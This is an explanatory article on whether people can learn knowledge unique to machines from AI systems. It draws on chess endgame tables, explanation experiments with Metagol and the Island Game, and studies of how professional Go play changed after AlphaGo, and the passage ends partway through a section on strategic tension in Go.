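# Whether AI systems can teach people things no human knew, and what that means for human-AI collaboration

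## What it means for a machine to know something people do not

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes find strategies, designs and proofs that no person had found. People can use such a result without learning anything from it. It is a separate question whether they can also learn from it, so that they can then do or explain something they could not before. Computer scientists, physicists and philosophers of science have all worked on this question.

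Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space that reach Earth from events such as colliding stars. Hundreds of researchers have worked on their design over the past twenty to thirty years. The physicist Mario Krenn and two collaborators used AI algorithms to search for better designs and found more than a dozen that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than the human ones. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that the team can calculate what each design does, by hand or with software, but still could not see why the designs work after half a year of analysis.

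In an earlier search, in 2017, Krenn's group used one of its programs to find an unexpected way to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose properties stay correlated however far apart they are. The group worked out the idea behind it, and physicists can now apply that idea to other experiments without running the program. The machine's solutions held up under calculation in both searches, but the physicists learned some physics only from the earlier one.

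### Knowledge as useful information

Defining knowledge by what it lets an agent do avoids the argument about whether machines have beliefs. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person or a program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. They define knowledge as useful information, meaning information an agent can use to solve a task. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds.

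A person or a program knows something, in this sense, if it holds information that helps it solve a task it has not seen. The task has to be new because a child who has memorised the labels on fifty photographs of birds will score full marks on those fifty, even if the child has learned nothing about beaks. A new photograph would test whether the child can recognise birds by their features. Meeting this definition does not imply consciousness or justification, and a philosopher may well think that knowledge requires more. But the definition applies to both people and programs, which is necessary for comparing them.

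Schut and colleagues use H for what humans know and M for what machines know, with each set including the abilities that the knowledge brings. The two sets overlap, forming three regions.

The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know, and in chess it is large. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the program's internal workings, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. H − M is what only people know. AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas human players may also know how to use an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. M − H, or machine-unique knowledge, is what a machine can use to succeed at a task but no person yet knows. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the grandmaster study, had drawn much the same picture in a lecture summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk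 round-up 2* (2022). Her example of machine-only knowledge was Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, startling professional players.

This picture is a simplification. H is what people know collectively, so a club player can learn most of human chess from a machine, as from a book, without adding anything to H. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) make the same point about science in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. They note that whether an insight is new depends on whether one means new to a single scientist, to a field or in the whole of history. The boundary also moves, because whatever people learn from M − H becomes part of the overlap between M and H.

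Describing a new idea in ordinary language can make it look like an old one. Schut and colleagues observe that such a description will always resemble ideas people already have. In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue that people will need new words for the machines' concepts.

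### How a program can come to know more than its makers

Most of the machines that matter here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. These results are the network's activations for a given input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Programmers don't write the finished weights, and nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading them, so a network can hold knowledge that its makers lack.

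Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. Nobody shows the robot how to carry a mug, as they would if it learned by imitation, so it can learn a method that no human has ever used if that method earns more reward.

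In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, without human examples. It keeps what works, so its opponent improves as it does. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, describes the process as millions of "micro discoveries" that accumulate until some are new to people. AlphaZero learned chess this way. Language models start instead with vast amounts of human text, but Dharna and colleagues note that developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as mathematics and coding.

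In tree search, a program looks ahead by considering its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on, with the possibilities branching like a tree. The tree soon grows too large to explore in full, so the program has to choose which branches to follow. AlphaZero chooses using its network, which proposes likely moves and estimates how good each position is. It explores mostly the promising branches and uses the results to pick its move.

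Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons a machine can beat people. One is raw computation. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is close to a pure example. According to *Ten simple rules for navigating AI in science*, it could examine 200 million moves a second and routinely looked 14 moves ahead, but people wrote its rules for judging a position. A grandmaster can't learn much from that speed.

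A machine may instead reason in a new way about things that people already know. Krenn and colleagues cite an example from knot theory, the branch of mathematics that studies closed loops in space. Mathematicians used a hint from an AI system to relate quantities that nobody had connected before, then proved new theorems about the relation. Or the machine may have knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues group new reasoning and new knowledge together as superhuman knowledge and leave out computation.

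That is a sensible division, but it is hard to apply because AlphaZero combines search with a network that learned from millions of games. A sceptic can say that any brilliant move contains no idea and is only the result of more calculation than a person could manage, and inspecting the move will not settle whether that is right. Teaching people might settle it. If they study examples and then find the same kind of move on new boards, at human speed, they have learned something other than computation. If they do not improve, the result is less conclusive, because the machine may have had only calculation to offer or the lesson may have been bad.

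### Answers, strategies and principles

People can take an answer, a strategy or a principle from a machine, and each applies more widely than the one before. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver round the high street at half past three, and the driver gets home sooner. The driver has an answer, a correct result for that trip. If after some weeks the driver has learned to avoid the high street between three and four on weekdays, with or without the phone, the driver has a strategy, a way of acting that a person can repeat. If the driver then finds out that the jam comes from parents collecting their children from school, the driver has a principle, a reason that applies to new cases. The driver will then expect a clear road in the holidays and a jam outside a school in an unfamiliar town.

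One can tell these grades apart by testing a person on a new case without the machine. A driver who has only an answer is stuck when the app is off and the trip is different. A driver who has a strategy copes on an ordinary weekday but keeps making the detour through August, when it is no longer needed. A driver who has the principle stops making it then. Asking for an explanation is also worthwhile, but people may recite reasons they cannot apply or be unable to put into words the ones they do apply, so performance on new cases is safer evidence.

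Transfer means a gain in a person's unaided performance or understanding that comes from a machine's knowledge. The idea of judging a machine by how well it teaches people dates back to at least 1988, when the AI researcher Donald Michie set out three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, whose performance then improves.

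Muggleton et al., in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested Michie's highest standard experimentally. Their participants could not work out a concept about how things are related from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that a program called Metagol had produced. Some ideas seem hard for people to find but easy to use once stated. A failure to learn an idea from examples is therefore weak evidence that people cannot understand it.

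The standard in science is close to the standard for a principle. Krenn and colleagues take it from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Krenn and colleagues imagine a program that discovers the best material yet for storing energy. The material might transform batteries, but chemists would gain no understanding from it unless they could use the underlying principles in other settings without a computer. The detector designs fall short in the same way, because physicists can so far only show by calculation that they work.

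### Instrument, muse and teacher

Krenn and colleagues collected accounts from dozens of scientists who had learned something with the help of computers, and they describe three roles a machine could play in reaching that kind of understanding.

A machine can act as a "computational microscope", an instrument that shows people what no experiment can yet show them. People then have to understand what they see. For example, simulations of the coronavirus spike protein led biologists to a new view of the sugars attached to it.

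A machine can also be a source of inspiration. Researchers who used computers to study ammonia under high pressure expected a dense crystal of ordinary ammonia (NH₃) molecules. Their calculations instead gave alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now apply the principle at high pressures without running a simulation.

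In the last role the machine is itself an agent of understanding, able to apply an idea to new phenomena and explain it. Krenn and colleagues found no example in 2022, but they proposed a test for one. A teacher, a human scientist or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding. Passing is meant to be sufficient but not necessary proof, since a machine that understands the theory could still fail because it explains poorly or has a poor student.

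The test treats the ability to teach as a sign of understanding. Schut and colleagues, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, also see teaching as a goal in itself. They propose treating AI systems as teachers as well as problem solvers, the traditional view, and demanding the principles behind their decisions. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gave a reason that applies beyond chess, which is that human agency and capability should not come second. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) has since restated the proposal for language models, with the aim of keeping people from falling ever further behind in understanding them.

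A narrower argument rests on the purpose of science. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) grants that an engineer might be content with a system that predicts well and explains nothing. But it argues that basic science exists so that people can understand nature, and that they should therefore extract as much insight from machines as they can, even if some of what the machines represent is beyond them. This argument does not apply to everything people want from AI. Someone who only needs a more sensitive detector can build one of the new designs and look for the explanation later.

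Supporters of the proposal also differ over method. Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's ideas inside its network. Krenn and Champion point out that nobody learns from a human colleague by examining the colleague's neurons. They would build a "Teacher AI" that explains solutions, answers questions, sets exercises and tracks what the student has understood.

Researchers disagree about how far such teaching could go, and Krenn's own view seems to have shifted. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine could always teach people what it truly understood, even if that was far beyond what experts knew. By 2026 Krenn and Champion were less sure, because people have limited memory and think slowly, so they look for simplified models, while a machine with different resources might develop models that people cannot follow. Krenn and Champion also ask what would keep scientists working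 if their role shrank from explorer to student.

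## Chess endgame tables: perfect answers that experts struggle to learn from

A chess endgame is the last part of a game, when few pieces remain. For many endgames, computers have built tables that list the correct result of every position, so a program that looks up its moves in them never makes a mistake. Experts can study these tables for as long as they like, which makes endgames a good test of how much people can learn from answers alone.

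### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a table by working backwards from finished games. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks the positions in which Black is in checkmate. Next it marks the positions from which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every legal move by Black leads to a position already marked as a win for White. It keeps working backwards in this way until it finds no new positions to mark. White cannot force a win from any position left unmarked. Captures lead into smaller endgames, which the program has to solve first. Some tables count the moves to a winning capture instead of the moves to mate.

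Each mark follows from earlier marks, so the table must be right unless the program has a bug, which does happen. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) write in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to check a table is to build another from scratch and compare the two.

Their table for king and two bishops against king and knight had about 121 million entries, each recording whether White wins and in how many moves. A player can use the table to find the best move in any position, but the entries don't explain why it is best. The only justification is the full tree of moves and replies leading to the win, which nobody could read. To learn why a bishop belongs on one square and not another, a player has to compare positions and guess.

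### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for Black, the side with the knight. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king beside it. If White drives the king out, Black tries to set up the same position in another corner. Players continued to believe for more than a century that this endgame was generally a draw.

John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, suggested that Ken Thompson of Bell Labs compute the table. They published the result in 1983. The two bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions, even against the Kling and Horwitz defence.

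In Roycroft's example of a longest win, White captures the knight on move 66 and gives mate on move 69. In a real game, a perfect defender could claim a draw before then, because the rules normally allow this after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Roycroft divided the 66 moves into five phases. White first spends about a dozen moves freeing a trapped piece. Black then retreats for about fourteen moves into the old defensive formation, and White takes about eight more to force Black's king out so that Black cannot rebuild the formation. The fourth phase lasts more than twenty moves. Roycroft could not find it in any textbook and wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". Black loses the knight in the last dozen moves or so.

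Donald Michie wanted to know whether an expert could master such an endgame with the table's help. His subject, Roycroft, was a strong player but not a master, and Michie and Hayes-Michie call him the world's foremost endgame scholar. From October 1984, Roycroft studied the endgame with any aid he liked except the table, though he could use twelve lines of play already taken from it. He then played against the table. In the second part of the study, he had unlimited access to the table and could look up all the best moves in any position and the number of moves left to the win. The researchers then measured his play again.

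Roycroft did not master the whole endgame, but he reached what the report calls at least partial mastery. He learned straight away that the endgame is a win, and over time he learned parts of a strategy. This is only one person's result, but a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why he didn't master the rest. Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett had earlier tested him on rook against knight, another endgame that people had not fully understood before a computer solved it, and he played the winning side without a wrong move.

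### Thirteen masters and a harder endgame

Michie's team then turned to queen against two bishops, which they thought even harder for people to understand. Roycroft sent thirteen masters and analysts a winning line of maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. He enclosed his five phases of the bishops' win as a guide. Three replied, and all asked to remain anonymous.

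The three masters disagreed about how to divide up the play. One saw no phases, only recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away to control important squares. Another saw three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third also found phases but wondered whether people invent them to make the moves easier to follow. This master recognised all the short manoeuvres but could see no pattern that would tell a player which one to use next, and suspected that none existed.

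The third master still thought the computer had taught players something useful. Players now knew that the queen wins unless Black reaches one particular defensive position, or perhaps a few like it, so they would try to win where they might once have agreed to a draw. However, knowing that a position is winnable does not show them how to win it.

This is weak evidence that the endgame has no pattern, because the response rate was low and only one line of play was used. The respondents might have found more with further examples, as the third master said.

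John Nunn, a grandmaster and mathematician, was among the thirteen invited. He later went through Thompson's tables for more than twenty combinations of pieces and published his findings in three books, in 1992, 1994 and 1995. He selected and simplified the results so that a player could use them at the board, and by the third book he was confident that authors would go on finding more human-friendly explanations of endgames. His books show that an expert can extract usable rules from a table by hand, but they are not a controlled test of how much readers improved.

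### Why some tables are learnable

Roycroft's mixed results and Nunn's success make sense if learning a table is a kind of compression. Nobody can memorise 121 million entries, so a person can learn a table only if a short set of rules reproduces most of what matters in it.

Some tables compress very well. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe one for a white king, a white rook and a black king, which records, among other things, whether each arrangement is legal with White to move. Three pieces on 64 squares can be arranged in 262,144 ways (64 × 64 × 64). An arrangement is illegal if two pieces share a square, if the kings are next to each other, or if the black king is in check. Anyone who knows these three rules doesn't need that part of the table.

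As the third master pointed out, a player needs an organised procedure for winning and can take longer than the computer. The rules therefore do not have to match the table move for move and can be much simpler, provided they still win and, in a real game, win before the opponent can claim a draw. But Roycroft could not find such a procedure for all of the fourth phase of the bishops' win.

Shortening a computer's description of an endgame may not make it easier for a person to understand. Michie's team planned to store the queen against two bishops endgame as about 30 million positions instead of 121 million, using the symmetry of the board and the fact that each bishop stays on squares of one colour. That would save disk space but would not teach anyone to play the endgame. Other researchers had programs turn chess endgames into decision trees, which are branching lists of questions about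 a position. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex.

An expert's failure to find short rules does not prove that there are none. Michie hoped that programs could find the rules and then teach them to experts. He thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control with rules that people could not interpret. By the end of 1988 his team had a program called CIGOL that invented concepts from raw examples. Given two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, it first proposed a rule that was far too broad, and the user rejected it. It then invented a relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, which the user named "adjacent". CIGOL chose its steps by how much they shortened its program, so it was searching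 for compression. But what it learned here was a very small part of chess, far simpler than the bishops' win.

### Testing whether a machine's rules help people

To meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, a machine has to teach people well enough that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone. That comparison matters because people learn from examples anyway. Ai and colleagues write the effect of an explanation as a subtraction:

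effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score from the examples alone

A positive effect means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this standard should be a central aim for AI systems that do science, because it makes the value of an explanation measurable.

The experiments so far have taught people disguised versions of ideas that humans already had. They can show whether someone learns a rule from a machine, but not whether people can learn something that no human knew.

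Muggleton et al. tested 43 cognitive science students who knew the programming language Prolog. The task looked like chemistry, with made-up substances and reactions, but the hidden rule was the relation between grandparent and grandchild. Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. After seeing the rules that the program Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24.

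Some of that gain could have come from taking a similar test twice. But another 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33, far above 1.76. The rules helped, at least for students who could already read Prolog.

Ai and colleagues moved from classifying examples to playing a game. Their first three trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. They analysed results from online participants with middling starting scores, in two groups of 29. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and answered 15 more questions. Both groups saw the correct moves during training, and one also saw explanations based on a program's rules.

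The effect depended on how far ahead a player had to look:

| Position | Program's rule, in plain words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line of three | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two threats at once and leave the opponent with none | Better than self-learning (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat, let the opponent block it, then reach a two-move win | Worse after explanation (p = 0.005) |

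The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. By that measure, the evidence that the explanations did harm is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to be simple enough to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. Following the rule for a one-move win is no easier than looking for the win, and the rule for a three-move win is too complex to learn.

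They measure how hard a rule is to learn by counting the possible sets of rules a learner might have to search through. If there are *m* templates for a rule, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is

*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

The Island Game has four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven needed for the three-move strategy give about 34 billion. The participants' written answers suggested a limit of two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students. People who learned only part of the longer strategy may have played worse than they would have using their own judgement.

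This quantifies the idea that people need compressed knowledge, but the numbers are tentative because the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to test the theory. They also suggest teaching a complex strategy in smaller pieces. In a later experiment, published in 2023, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by combining shorter sorted lists.

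In the game and sorting experiments, people had designed the wording that turned the program's rules into explanations. In a 2025 study led by Lun Ai, Muggleton et al. tried using language models to do this instead. The task was to find one faulty part in an electrical circuit, and the strategy was to choose the test that splits the suspect parts most evenly. With eight equally likely suspects, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, rather than the seven usually left by a test that splits them one and seven.

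The study compared 40 people who learned alone, 62 who read explanations from the language models and 42 who read short explanations by an expert. All then tried new circuits, a similar problem with water pipes, and a search for a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done best on their first trial, the expert's explanations improved scores on the circuits by about one standard deviation compared with learning alone, while the language models' explanations made no difference. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so it needs repeating. The models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. Developers might use language models to choose explanations, but the models that acted as judges in this study preferred longer, more detailed explanations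 to the compact templates from the earlier experiments, and their ratings did not predict what people learned.

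## How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Go programs produced ideas that were new to every player, which did not happen in the experiments with Metagol's rules and the Island Game. Game records show how professionals played afterward.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. Experts have kept records of their games for centuries, so researchers can compare how professionals played before and after programs overtook them.

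### Move 37 and the corner patterns

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn from an early age to do this only on the third or fourth line. They believed that a shoulder hit on the fifth line let the opponent take too much territory underneath.

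David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the move was the operator's mistake. At DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game to the others stopped, then tried to work out what the move was for. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) notes that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

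To get a strategy from a single move in a single game, players had to find out when else such a move works. Within months, professionals were experimenting with early plays on the fifth line, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026).

DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, which earlier players refined over many generations. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero found the human joseki for itself during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), one of the first sequences it found was a standard beginner's joseki, and ten hours of training later it favoured a better one at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges.

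AlphaGo Zero played the human patterns, then found others that worked better against a strong opponent, itself. This is evidence that the new patterns are better than the human ones and not merely different. Silver says that professionals now study the new patterns and use them in top competitions, so these patterns no longer belong to M − H.

### Grading 5.8 million moves

Players can adopt a machine's moves without playing any better. To find out whether they had improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. Their grader was KataGo, a program much stronger than any person. For each position it chose its own best move, and the researchers compared its estimated win rate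 after that move with its estimate after the move the professional had played. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all. The decision quality index is

index = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in per cent.

Suppose KataGo gives Black a 54% chance of winning after the best move and 51% after the move Black chose. The difference is 3 points, so the index is 97. The best move would have scored 100. A player who is losing can still score well: choosing a move that gives a 19% chance of winning when the best move gives 20% scores 99. Researchers can therefore compare moves from different games and decades. However, the index is less sensitive in lopsided positions, because a player with a 2% chance of winning cannot score below 98, however bad the move.

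After allowing for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that quality had changed little from 1950 to 2016. It then rose sharply.

The novelty index measures how early a game departs from all earlier games in an archive. It is 60 minus the number of the first move that produces a sequence no earlier game contains. If a game's first nine moves repeat an earlier game and the tenth is new, the index is 50. The index tends to fall over time because a growing archive leaves fewer new sequences to find. After 2016 it jumped, so players were departing from known sequences earlier.

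Their regression, which allows for the player and the stage of the game, implies these average values of the quality index, in points above or below familiar moves before superhuman AI:

| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Before AlphaGo, players lost about 0.6 points when they departed from known play, and afterwards they lost only about 0.1. This is a large change for novel moves, but most of the overall improvement came from other moves. Each game has one novel move by this definition, and an extra half-point gain on one move in 60 adds less than 0.01 to the average. Novelty might still have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused any of the rise in quality.

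### Memorisation or understanding

Memorising the program's moves does not fully explain why players' scores rose. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation by dropping every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining 60%, where players had chosen a different move, also improved.

The researchers also found that moves 21 to 50 improved. By move 21, 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the archive, so players can't be replaying memorised games. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line also improved. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that sequences copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

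Together these tests show that players did more than repeat the program's first choices, but they do not rule out every kind of rote learning. A move memorised from KataGo's second choice, or from another program's first choice, would still count as the player's own idea. Players can also memorise one corner at a time, so the whole board may be new at move 25 while the lower left corner follows a pattern the player has rehearsed many times. Selection may also distort the comparison. If players match the program more often after 2016, the positions where they do not match it may be harder or easier than those left over from earlier years.

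Still, these professionals were playing without a program, mostly in positions they had never seen, and they chose better moves by KataGo's standard. If KataGo's grading is sound, they transferred what they had learned to new positions, which requires learning at least a strategy. It is less clear whether they also learned principles, because nobody tested them on positions where a new habit would be a mistake.

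### Who improved, and in which part of the game

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed the first 30 moves of 25,033 games played by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves. They graded the moves with another program, Leela Zero, and compared games before and after February 2017, when an update to a program called Leela gave the public its first Go program at least as strong as the best human.

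Before the update, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's move. The gap then narrowed by 0.756 percentage points, or about 30%. Players also made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game reduced their chance of winning by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before.

Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players, and within that group teenagers gained more than players in their twenties. Choi and colleagues think that younger professionals were more willing to use the programs and better at using them.

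The improvement was largest in the opening and shrank as the researchers included more of the game. Younger players' extra gain, for instance, was 0.209 points over the first 30 moves but 0.053 over the first 180. The second figure includes the opening, so the extra gain on later moves alone must have been even smaller.

One explanation is that players can learn openings by repetition. A professional who plays 100 games against a program sees similar openings in all of them, but will probably meet any particular later position only once. To improve at the later stages, players need ideas general enough to apply to new positions, and they have to find those ideas themselves if the program supplies only moves and numbers.

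### Seeing the program's evaluations

For a year and a half after the match with Lee, players had little to study except AlphaGo's games, and they argued about the reasons for its moves. Leela Zero, an open program they could run themselves, came out in October 2017. Tools such as Lizzie displayed the moves it was considering, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the sequence it predicted would follow. A player who disagreed could enter a different move and see how the program would respond.

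Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used these two dates to study whether players had learned from AlphaGo's moves or from the open programs. They graded 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020, again with Leela Zero. The gap between the professionals and the program barely changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves, but it narrowed clearly once they had the open programs.

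The researchers conclude that people learn more when they can observe an AI system's reasoning. That is plausible, but the "reasoning" here is a list of probabilities and likely continuations, which doesn't explain why a move is good. Unlike AlphaGo's published games, the open programs also let players analyse as many positions as they liked, including ones from their own games, and get immediate feedback on their mistakes. Any of this might have helped, as might the extra time players had had to absorb the new style.

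John Roycroft had similar access to the chess endgame table but only partly mastered the endgame he studied. He needed a complete method, because a single gap could keep him from winning. A Go professional benefits from every small improvement, even without a complete method.

### Did the programs cause the improvement?

All three studies grade players with the same kind of program that players train with. Two of them used Leela Zero, which South Korea's national team also uses. A player who imitates the program will score better whether or not that helps them win games.

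Shin, Kim and Kim describe a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program during an online match in 2020 and later confessed. The player's average gap was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in the player's 51 other matches. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that their measure works, but it also means that the measure can't distinguish between a program's moves that a player understands, has memorized or gets from a hidden computer.

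There are still good reasons to trust the grader. A person would almost never win a game against the best programs, though programs misjudge certain positions. In the Korean games, winners had smaller gaps than losers, 3.43 points against 3.88. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe a study of 300 years of human games, in which players' choices increasingly agreed with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players had no program to copy for most of that time, so some of the agreement must reflect what they had worked out for themselves.

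The best evidence is game results, which do not depend on a grader's judgment of the moves. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' chance of winning rose by about 3 percentage points after the Go programs came out, and that better moves accounted for part of the rise.

Nearly every professional could use the programs, so there is also no clean comparison group. Choi and colleagues used Japanese players as a partial one, because interest in AlphaGo was much lower in Japan than in China and South Korea. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. This difference probably understates the programs' effect, since Japanese players used them too.

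Shin, Kim and Kim found a better comparison in South Korea's compulsory military service. Players in the army had no powerful computer and little free time, and could enter at most one tournament match a month. They did not improve after the open programs appeared, and the gap for other players fell by 0.278 points relative to theirs. While only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also checked whether army life itself had made players worse. Those who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not fallen behind.

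However, the conscripts missed both the programs and the conversations in which other players passed on what they had found. Missing those conversations mattered little in 2015, because there was less new to hear, so comparison with the earlier group cannot show whether the programs or the conversations made the difference. The evidence supports the claim that the programs caused the improvement in the opening, but it does not separate players who learned directly from a machine from those who learned from colleagues who had.

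### Have openings become more uniform?

If professional players all learn from the same AI programs, they may end up playing the same way. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After the programs' release, that share rose to as much as 37%, and the pattern that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before.

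The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the patterns' squared shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their moves, only very good players can understand the purpose of a new pattern and know how to follow it up. This is plausible if using even a short sequence well requires some understanding. But top players also have more reason to prepare thoroughly, and they may just have memorised more.

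Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The variety of these openings had been falling since the 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo.

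The earlier decline coincided with a change in who played whom, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against blaming AI for convergence without separating the effects of the programs from those of the player networks that spread the programs' ideas.

These findings are compatible because the first two stones usually go in different corners and do not determine how the players later contest a corner. A professional can open traditionally and then play a corner sequence that was unknown in 2015. After 15 stable years, the corner patterns converged too suddenly for a slow change in the network of players to be the main cause, although a well-connected network probably helped the new patterns spread.

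Greater uniformity is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. They compared sequences of moves across the whole board, and players can combine a few corner patterns in many ways.

Something similar may be happening in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that on an online chess platform, players who had received more AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings as a group (correlation −0.59). But players choose how much feedback to seek, so those who seek more may differ in other ways.

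Convergence is harmful if the programs are wrong about a pattern, because fewer players will try the alternatives. It may also help players, since Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less of their thinking time on corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare in advance.

### Beyond the opening

The evidence that players improved after move 50 is weak. Shin, Kim and Kim found no visible change in quality between moves 51 and 140, where human play also falls furthest short of the program's. A larger study found gains up to move 50 but did not cover moves after 60.

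Professionals now seem to play the middle of the game differently. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many groups of stones and disputed areas are unsettled and the fate of each depends on the others.

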